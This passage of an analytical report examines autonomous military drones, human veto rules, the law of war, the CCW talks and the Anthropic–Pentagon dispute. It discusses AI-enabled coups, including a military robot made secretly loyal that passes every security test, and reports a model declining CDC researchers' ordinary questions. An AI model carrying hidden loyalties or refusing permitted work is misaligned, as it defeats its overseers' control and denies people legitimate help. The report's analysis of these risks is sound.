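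Hegseth has also tried to speed up approvals. In October he asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away". On 28 September he signed a memo on counter-drone systems, some of which are weapons. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a significant change creates new risk, and officials will give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

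The memo weakens the veto over fielding these systems but leaves the rules on when troops may use them unchanged. An official who rejects a request must now sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, which makes refusing more trouble. Quicker approval is easier to justify for a device that shoots down drones than for one that attacks vehicles, though the Patriot accidents show that air defences can also kill friendly pilots.

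Britain's Defence Investment Plan promises to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". Tollast reports that the British Army has several hundred trained tactical drone operators, probably less than half a percent of the force. He adds that Britain has been reluctant to buy drones because it fears they will quickly become obsolete. Rapid AI progress could likewise delay purchases if forces decide to wait for next year's model.

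### What slows them down

Replicator shows how far a programme can fall short even with strong political support. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) quotes T.S. Allen, who directed the programme's first phase, as saying his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones" by the time he left in the summer of 2025. Thousands more were on contract.

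The Pentagon has not published a total for Replicator. The DOD Office of Inspector General examined whether the drones met the needs of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, but its *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is classified. Outsiders therefore know that Replicator missed its target, but not by how much or how useful the drones were.

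A lack of AI is unlikely to be the main reason Replicator missed its timetable. Its purchases included existing designs such as the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone. In October 2023 the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the Pentagon's purchasing system was "simply not capable" of meeting the timetable except in very limited circumstances, and he seems to have been right. Better AI may still matter for the programme's later ambitions, such as swarming, which the Congressional Research Service thinks would probably require advances in AI, communications or both.

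The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government programmes for Congress, finds similar problems across the Pentagon. Delivering a new weapon takes 12 years on average, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*. That average includes aircraft and satellites, so a small drone should take much less time. In the Navy, frequent changes of leadership left the goals for robotic systems unclear, and those systems had to compete with established programmes for money.

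Parts shortages have probably also delayed deliveries. Eleven companies that did well in a Pentagon competition received orders for 22,320 FPV drones, to be delivered within four and a half months. More than five months later, they had delivered 13,440, or 60%, and only three companies had finished, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. He thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China, because US law bars the military from using Chinese ones. The Pentagon now wants about 60,000 more drones from the winners of a second competition, reports Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Large orders may persuade suppliers to expand, but they could make waits longer in the meantime.

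Testing also takes time, and some of Roblin's delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) warns that the Pentagon often starts rapid programmes before their technology is ready. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that seven of the eight rapid programmes GAO examined in detail still relied on immature technology. Forty of the 48 programmes in the wider assessment had staffing problems. A force that is short of soldiers may seek autonomy, but it will get it later if it also lacks engineers and purchasing officials.

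Forces then have to train people to use what they buy. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the US military has been slow to apply lessons from recent wars to its training and doctrine. Hegseth wants to test new systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. This could help the military apply those lessons sooner, but troops could also discover some faults while fighting.

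Evidence of commanders' distrust is thinner and mostly consists of individual accounts. Major Polozhukhno keeps an operator in control of every drone in his unit, and the commanders at Fort Campbell chose robots one by one when they could not trust the software. Distrust of an unreliable weapon is reasonable, so better software should reduce it. Training and a record of successful use might also reduce it, even without better software.

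### Money and organisational change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the nine-country study of automation bias, has a broader explanation for such delays. According to his *adoption-capacity theory*, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), an innovation spreads slowly if it needs a lot of money or organisational change.

The money an innovation requires, or its *financial intensity*, depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian companies already make the technology. A force's ability to change, or its *organisational capital*, depends on how much it invests in experiments, how narrowly it defines its main task and how old it is. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights. Horowitz found that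 older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while many newer groups did.

On this theory, small drones should spread widely because they are cheap and use civilian chips and cameras. Forces with fewer established habits should make the best use of them. Ukraine fits the theory, since it expanded its army during a war and created a separate drone branch in 2024. The US Navy also fits, since it had plenty of money but struggled to move it away from ships and aircraft. The planned US command is partly meant to solve this organisational problem. The Senate Appropriations Committee doubts that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will bring the improvements it wants.

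The theory is better at explaining how quickly armed forces adopt an innovation than why they want it. It is also easy to explain a failure afterwards by saying that the organisation could not change. The shortage of parts fits the theory less well, because Roblin does not blame it on a lack of money or effort.

Limited adoption capacity may also slow software less than hardware. A force that already owns 100,000 drones with suitable processors could install new targeting software without buying more drones or creating a new command. Tollast thinks today's drone chips will remain useful for years as their software improves. If so, AI progress might have its largest effect after forces have bought the machines, when one update could give a whole fleet more authority. To keep their fielding veto, officials would need to test that update as carefully as a new weapon.

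### What to watch over the next two years

The most useful figure would be the share of strikes in which software chose the target, but no force publishes it. Several other observations by the end of 2028 could help to separate the causes:

| What to compare | What would suggest that AI is driving adoption | What would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drones with and without a reliable link | Pilots let software choose targets even when the link works | Software chooses targets only where jamming cuts the link |
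| Dates of software updates | Drones gain more authority within months of an advance in AI | Drones gain more authority after heavy losses or new forms of jamming |
| US plans and spending | Autonomy spreads on existing drones even if Congress provides little new money | Autonomy spreads only as fast as Congress pays for new machines |
| Forces with full and empty ranks | Both delegate at a similar pace | Short-handed forces delegate much sooner |
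| Reasons for relaxing a rule | Tests show that new software makes fewer mistakes | A rival fields autonomous weapons, and the tests show no improvement |

None of these comparisons would settle the question alone. For example, a force might install better software in response to jamming, or publish favourable test results because it had already decided to match a rival.

A lasting ceasefire in Ukraine would be an especially good test of whether the war or AI progress is pushing armies towards autonomy, because jamming and casualties would fall sharply while AI continued to improve. If both armies then stopped giving their drones more authority, the demands of the war would probably have been the cause. If they carried on at the same pace, better AI would be a more likely cause, though they might also be preparing for the next war.

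## Do current rules guarantee a human veto?

None of the main rules guarantees that a person can stop every strike. US policy requires that a person be able to stop some weapons but allows others that nobody can call off after launch. The law of war requires commanders to cancel an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful, but governments disagree about whether commanders must keep the means to do so. In November 2026, governments agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

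### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate".

A commander can exercise that judgement before launch. For example, she might study a stretch of road, limit a drone to that road for one hour and send it to find and strike military trucks. The officials who review such weapons could consider that enough judgement about using force, in which case nobody would have to approve the strike on each truck.

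The department's demands depend on the type of weapon. Here is how they would apply to four examples:

| Weapon | Class | Senior review? | Must a person be able to stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself to a truck its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No | No, but an operator must have chosen the target |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Operator-supervised, defensive | No | Yes |
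| Drone that hunts for trucks while a supervisor watches | Operator-supervised, offensive | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that hunts for trucks with its radio off | Autonomous, unsupervised | Yes | No |

The department calls an autonomous weapon *operator-supervised* if its design lets operators end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. But developers do not have to build supervised weapons. A developer who wants a drone to hunt with its radio off can submit an unsupervised design for senior review. A supervised weapon can skip this review if it fires only at equipment and defends a base, ship or vehicle.

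Two other requirements resemble a veto. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must have clear procedures for trained operators to switch its functions on and off. The department's principles for AI call for a way to deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". Neither requirement helps the operator of a drone that has lost its link. The second also applies to faults, and a drone that correctly recognises an ammunition truck is behaving as intended, even if a school bus has just stopped beside it.

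The senior review is a substantial check on the design. Before development, three officials verify, among other things, that the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look at test results, training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

A piloted drone also needs this review if new software makes it autonomous. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Officials should therefore get to review an update that gives a whole fleet more authority, provided the service that owns the drones recognises that the change is large enough to require it.

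But they can also approve a weapon that nobody can stop. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the department issued the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the requirement for appropriate human judgement. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, reproduces a legislative provision on giving notice of such waivers. Notice would make a waiver harder to hide but would not prevent it.

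Outsiders can't tell how strict the officials are. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on how it reviews any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### From starting an action to monitoring it

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates a smaller human role in each strike. The doctrine is unpublished, but Bloomberg reporters read it, and NDTV carried their story. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts today's systems, in which a person initiates actions, with ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". The chapter warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

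Monitoring amounts to a veto only if the person monitoring can intervene in time. "Human monitoring" could describe level 6 on the automation scale, where the operator has a limited time to object, or level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator. The quoted passages do not make clear which level the Pentagon means.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But a statement to the press is not a rule, and the department can decide which decisions are "critical" and therefore need a person. A commander could also be in charge of a mission without seeing any of its strikes.

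The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that involve AI but does not provide any. A chapter about the future does not authorise a particular weapon, so developers still have to follow the directive.

### An overdue revision

President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by the White House on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In mid-November, Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), an AFP report, still gave "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American standard. The Pentagon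 may have finished a revision without publicising it, but for now the public can judge its policy only by the 2023 text.

The public part of the memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to require human approval of strikes. It calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The White House also ordered a classified annex.

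This definition could include a veto, but a force might also meet it without one. If a drone struck a vegetable truck and engineers corrected its software the next day, the force would have monitored an outcome and taken corrective action, even if no one could have stopped the strike.

The White House also wants to prevent companies from disabling or restricting AI systems that US forces depend on, which would remove a different veto, the supplier's. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision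 to use force.

There is a reasonable case against letting suppliers decide this. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. A commander could also lose access to a system during a war because an executive objected to its use. But the Pentagon could keep companies from controlling its weapons and still require its own officers to approve each strike.

Analysts disagree about how far the revision should go. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that selects targets and directs drones, as well as the drones. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so the Pentagon might decide that it doesn't cover such software. Tan wants the definitions updated rather than overhauled.

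CSIS has a good point, because a drone that follows every order may be no safer than the software that sends the orders. But the CSIS definition would cover only software that attacks without further action by an operator. It would not cover a program that ranks thousands of names for hurried officers to approve. And officials who reviewed the targeting software could approve it without requiring a human veto.

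The Pentagon can rewrite any of these rules itself, because they are department policy rather than law. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate committee has approved draft legislation on AI and autonomous weapons. If Congress passed it, the Pentagon could not undo its provisions alone.

### Other countries' standards

Other governments use similar phrases to mean different things. Australia's coalition partners have three policy wordings, all based on the same law, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. AFP reports that France maintains that a human must remain in the decision-making loop. This sounds stricter than the American standard, but the decision could be to launch a mission or to make a particular strike.

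In a 2022 defence ministry policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Real-time supervision would count, but so could setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand. A British commander could therefore meet the standard with a mission veto alone.

China has come closest to judging weapons by whether people can stop them. In papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can terminate once they have started. It would accept highly autonomous weapons if people could suspend them at any time. But the description of unacceptable weapons also includes other features, such as indiscriminate effects and the ability to learn beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features to be unacceptable,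 a drone that nobody can stop might still be allowed. China was also proposing what a treaty should cover, not announcing a rule for its own forces.

Russia has argued in its papers for the talks that people should keep control of these weapons and be able to deactivate them. It also wants each state to choose the form of control and does not think an operator has to exercise it directly. The V2U drones recovered without communications equipment are hard to reconcile with people being able to deactivate them, unless Russia counts a preset limit or a timer as enough.

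*Israel* has said at the talks that human judgement will always be part of developing and using such weapons, throughout their life cycle. That judgement could include an engineer's choices years before a strike, so the statement does not guarantee that anyone will be watching when the weapon fires.

Ukraine reportedly has the most specific rule, which requires a person to be involved in the final stage of an attack. However, its forces have reportedly tested drones that attacked without human involvement at that stage.

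### Does the law of war require a veto?

Zampaglione and Sanchez Miguel Castro describe the rules for autonomous weapons as "contested and incomplete" in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (2026). The basic duties of an attacker are much less disputed. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out three of them:

- *Distinction.* Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. The ammunition truck is a lawful target, but the vegetable truck is not.
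- *Proportionality.* They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The ammunition truck may be off limits while a school bus is next to it.
- *Precautions.* They must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

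Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, though both accept versions of these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

The duty to cancel is the closest the protocol comes to requiring a veto. But the protocol does not specify who has to notice that something has changed, so if nobody is watching the road, the school bus may never become apparent to anyone. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty covers only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, a supervisor with a working link must stop the strike once she sees the bus, but a commander who has lost contact with the drone has no duty to cancel.

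Those who think the law implies human control point out that the protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. Whether harm is excessive depends on the circumstances, and a commander cannot weigh the harm from striking a truck she does not know exists. She may also have failed to take feasible precautions if she sent a drone that nobody could recall when she had a recallable one available.

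The US government agrees that the duties fall on people. It argues that a commander can fulfil them before launch by judging whether the weapon is likely to hit only lawful targets in the chosen area and time. The protocol never mentions human control, and armies lawfully fire artillery shells that they cannot recall. A commander might argue that taking precautions means relying on the machine if tests show that it makes fewer mistakes than her tired reviewers.

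Part of the dispute is over what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander launches drones that make 100 strikes in an hour, and she expects 95 to hit ammunition trucks and five to hit vegetable trucks by mistake. If the whole mission is one attack, she can weigh the harm to the five civilian trucks against the advantage of hitting the other 95, and might conclude that the harm is not excessive. If each strike is an attack, someone has to judge each truck, and five of the strikes offer no military advantage. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which fits either reading.

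Veto control is also hard to reconcile with the protocol's rule on doubt. If attackers are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Under veto control, a reviewer who stays silent because she is unsure lets the strike go ahead. A force could reply that its software has already resolved the doubt, but the strength of that reply depends on the force's evidence about how often the software's nominations are wrong.

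It is hard to argue that the law requires a live veto over every strike, because that would forbid most artillery. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, but a drone may search for hours, and the commander's judgement becomes less reliable as people move. The longer a weapon searches and the more civilians are nearby, the stronger the case that feasible precautions include some way to call it off.

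### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. At a five-day conference that ended early on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts can also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. The instrument could therefore be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

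The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the Geneva talks a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots called the outcome the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

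Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on weapons that kill without a person giving the final order. The United States and others opposed a specific mandate to negotiate one. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most members support. The month before, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations. That committee includes every UN member and decides by vote.

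Supporters of a treaty give both moral and practical reasons. Guterres calls these weapons "morally repugnant", an objection that would stand even if they made fewer mistakes than people. The ICRC emphasises unpredictability. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or have effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest.

These bans would not guarantee a veto over individual strikes. A drone that looks for military trucks targets vehicles, even though each truck has a driver, so it might fall under the restrictions rather than the ban on targeting people. The terms of those restrictions would then determine whether anyone could stop a strike.

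Opponents of the treaty argue that existing law is enough, as Russia has for years. The United States has also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties by striking more accurately, so a broad ban might forbid a weapon that would have spared civilians. This is possible, and the treaty's supporters need to answer it. But even an accurate weapon's choices are worth checking when the communications link works and a person has time to judge.

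The experts may find it easier to agree on wording than on a human veto. Their 2023 report, which all members accepted, asked states, when necessary, to limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are set in advance and don't give anyone the power to stop a strike. Drafts since 2024 have also used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Preset limits could satisfy that phrase under Britain's 2022 policy, whereas China's 2022 paper would call for the ability to suspend the weapon at any time. Both countries could therefore accept the phrase and still give their supervisors very different powers.

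The experts would have to be more specific to guarantee a veto. They could require that a person be able to stop each attack until a stated moment, and that a weapon break off if it loses its communications link. They would also need exceptions for shells and missiles that a person has aimed at a known target, or armies would reject the rule immediately. Militaries would mainly object that an enemy could stop a whole attack by jamming the links.

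Even a strong text would take years to come into force. The last protocol CCW members adopted, on explosives left behind after wars, took three years. At that pace, one adopted in late 2028 would take effect in late 2031, and it would bind only the states that consented to it.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without US or Russian agreement. Governments did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines after the CCW had failed to. Many countries destroyed their stocks under the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted the option of using mines again.

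## Does replacing soldiers remove people who could refuse an order?

Replacing soldiers with machines does remove people who could refuse an order if the machines need few people to run them, which is not yet true of most drones. How much protection would be lost is harder to say, because soldiers have often carried out abusive orders and commanders can replace those who refuse.

### The coup argument

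The members of a force hold a veto because they can refuse to take part in an operation. The argument that robots weaken this veto has four steps:

1. Using force on a large scale has always required many people's cooperation.
2. Some of those people refuse orders they consider unlawful or abusive, and leaders who expect refusals are more careful about what they order.
3. Nobody has to persuade, pay or frighten an obedient machine into cooperating.
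4. As forces employ fewer people and more machines, their commanders therefore gain power that fewer people can check.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, takes this argument furthest. It points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, all of whom could be replaced by advanced AI systems "singularly loyal" to one person. A head of state might press for military robots that put his commands above the law, and the military might rush to field them without safeguards because it is competing with a rival. He might not need many robots, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. After a coup, strikes might achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work.

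A person or group might also make a military robot secretly loyal to them during its development. The robot could pass every security test and later help that person or group seize power.

Davidson and colleagues discuss AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They stress that this requires capabilities far beyond those that existed when they wrote in 2025. An FPV drone with a crew of three does little to reduce a commander's dependence on people. Even a force with many autonomous weapons would need people to load, launch and repair them. But a mechanic who charges a drone's battery may never learn whom it will attack, so she may not know there is anything to refuse.

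Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has raised similar worries in different terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, in which he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and red lines to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A month later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because AI was too unreliable. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on such weapons to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. This supports the second step of the argument, but the statement does not mention coups. He also thought these weapons might prove critical to national defence, so he was not asking for a permanent ban.

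Some rough arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an order succeeds only if the people in 20 key posts all carry it out, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is:

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If machines reduce the 20 posts to two, the chance rises to:

0.9^2 = 81%

But a commander can often replace a person who refuses. If he can do this once for each of the 20 posts, and the replacements are just as likely to refuse, a post blocks the order only if both people refuse, which has a 1% chance. The order then succeeds about as often as it would with only two posts and no replacements:

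0.99^20 ≈ 82%

Soldiers watch one another when deciding whether to obey, so a unit may obey an order that most of its members would have refused alone, or a few refusals may spread through the ranks.

### How often do soldiers refuse?

The best-known evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of the campaigns sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones, and were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. In the Philippines in 1986, troops sent against mutinous soldiers refused to attack the crowds protecting the mutineers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled within days.

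These figures count campaigns rather than orders, so they do not show how often soldiers refuse. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since soldiers have less to fear from abandoning a president who is already losing. But a leader who expects his troops to refuse may never give the order, and no data set can count those cases.

In other well-documented cases, most soldiers obeyed. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and the army, including his former troops, cleared the streets, killing at least hundreds of people. The historian Christopher Browning describes another case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men told them to kill the Jewish women, children and old people of a Polish village, but let the older policemen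 opt out. Only about a dozen men stepped forward at first. More dropped out once the shooting had started, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people.

A few refusals can save lives even when they do not stop an operation. In 1968, US soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers, had the villagers flown out, and reported the killings. Even soldiers who obey can testify later, whereas the person who gave the order may control a drone's records. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that AI could carry out weapons research without human workers who might blow the whistle.

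Soldiers have carried out most coups, which also complicates the argument. A government that replaced disloyal soldiers with machines might be safer from its own generals, as long as no general controlled the machines. The danger in the fourth step therefore depends on both how many soldiers remain and how many people share control of the machines.

### Are humans a source of restraint?

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, disputes the assumption that human soldiers act with restraint. He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and controls his anger. Decades of psychological research show that biases, emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially when they are in danger. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to obey the laws of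 war better than soldiers ever have.

Heller gives three replies to the objection that machines lack compassion. Soldiers do not need compassion to comply with the law. Stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good. Compassion can also lead to bad results, for instance if a soldier spares a fighter who goes on to kill others.

This is a serious challenge to the second step. The soldiers at My Lai were angry about recent casualties, and a machine would not have acted out of revenge. But Heller is mainly defending law-compliant weapons against the claim that humans would do better. The coup argument concerns a leader who wants to break the law, and a machine's lack of anger is no protection against him if it carries out his orders.

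Heller also argues that the people who determine which individuals and objects an autonomous weapon will target make the decision to kill, not the weapon itself. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the machine, but it makes unchecked power more worrying. An official who sets the targeting rules for 1,000 drones decides for all of them, whereas 1,000 soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd would each have to decide whether to obey.

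### Machines that decline unlawful attacks

Engineers could try to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers adopt rules under which their systems follow the law and do not assist coups.

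Such a machine would have some advantages over a soldier. Unlike General Xu, it would have no reason to fear prison, and it would not follow an unlawful order because its comrades did. If the rule worked in one machine, it should work in every copy.

But a leader who controls the software could also remove the rule from every copy at once. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards, though they think no one person could remove others, such as oversight by other parts of government.

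The machine would also need enough information to recognise an unlawful order. Suppose an official tells a group of drones that the people outside a parliament are terrorists. The drones may have no way to detect that these people are voters protesting against a stolen election. Officials can lie to soldiers too, but soldiers live in the country and may have relatives in the crowd.

A force may not want weapons that can refuse orders, because software that mistakenly declined 1% of lawful orders might decline one to shoot down a missile heading for a ship. In court, the Pentagon raised a similar fear about Anthropic's models.

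### Would lawful machines show mercy?

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may obey the law better than people do, but still object to them. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy combatants but do not require it. A soldier might see an enemy conscript washing in a river, with his rifle out of reach. The conscript is usually a lawful target, but the soldier can let him live. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would kill him. Shany and Shereshevsky warn that such machines would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized".

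Shany and Shereshevsky consider the freedom to hold back fundamental to human dignity and to preserving some humanity in war. Their objection therefore does not depend on the machine making mistakes, and better AI would not resolve it.

A commander could program the weapon to spare unarmed soldiers, which might save more conscripts than leaving the choice to individuals. Many forces already give their troops rules stricter than the law. But a commander can write such a rule only for situations she has thought of, and nobody who sees the man in the river decides whether to spare him. Whether that matters depends on whether we value mercy only for the lives it saves or also for the choice itself. Heller's reply applies either way, because the conscript may kill someone the next day.

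Showing mercy is easier under consent control, because a supervisor can spare the conscript by doing nothing. Under veto control, she has to stop the strike before time runs out, and may then have to explain to her commander why she let a lawful target go.

### Programmers and legislators

Programmers can refuse to build weapons. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon's Project Maven. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes their view that Google "should not be in the business of war". The protest led Google to let its contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. Palantir now makes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project and helped US staff prepare targets in Iran.

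Programmers also have to refuse early, usually before they know how anyone will use their code. AI may also weaken their power to refuse. The group in Yemen that used copies of Claude as an engineering team needed fewer software engineers, so fewer people could have objected.

*Legislators* can withhold money or prohibit a weapon. They act openly and answer to voters, which gives their refusal more legitimacy than a programmer's. But they usually work too slowly to stop an order a commander gives tonight. During a coup, a leader might ignore them, and they would then need soldiers or police willing to side with them.

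Voters put pressure on legislators to avoid wars that kill many of their own country's soldiers. The objection to autonomous weapons that Heller finds most persuasive is that replacing soldiers would weaken this pressure and make it easier for democracies to go to war. He thinks critics understate the problem, since weapons that killed fewer civilians would remove another reason to avoid war. But he sees this as an objection to modern warfare in general, because most weapons developed over the past century have also made it easier to go to war.

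### Anthropic's refusal

Suppliers can also refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

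Amodei argued that autonomous weapons relying on unreliable AI would put American troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He offered to work with it to make the technology more reliable, and to help it switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

The Pentagon gave several reasons for rejecting the restrictions:

- *Authority.* Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche says operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".
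- *Legality.* The department did not want contract terms that restricted it more than the law did.
- *Reliability in combat.* It feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives.
- *Trust.* Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. The company told the department before the ban that it had no objection to that use.

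On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because Hegseth was treating the company as a danger to national security and its product as essential to it. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

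Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Does the law require hostile intent by the supplier? | Yes | No |
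| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation remains in force |

The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court found the Pentagon's fear of a refusal during an operation reasonable, partly because Claude had declined researchers' questions at another agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The California court had noted that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

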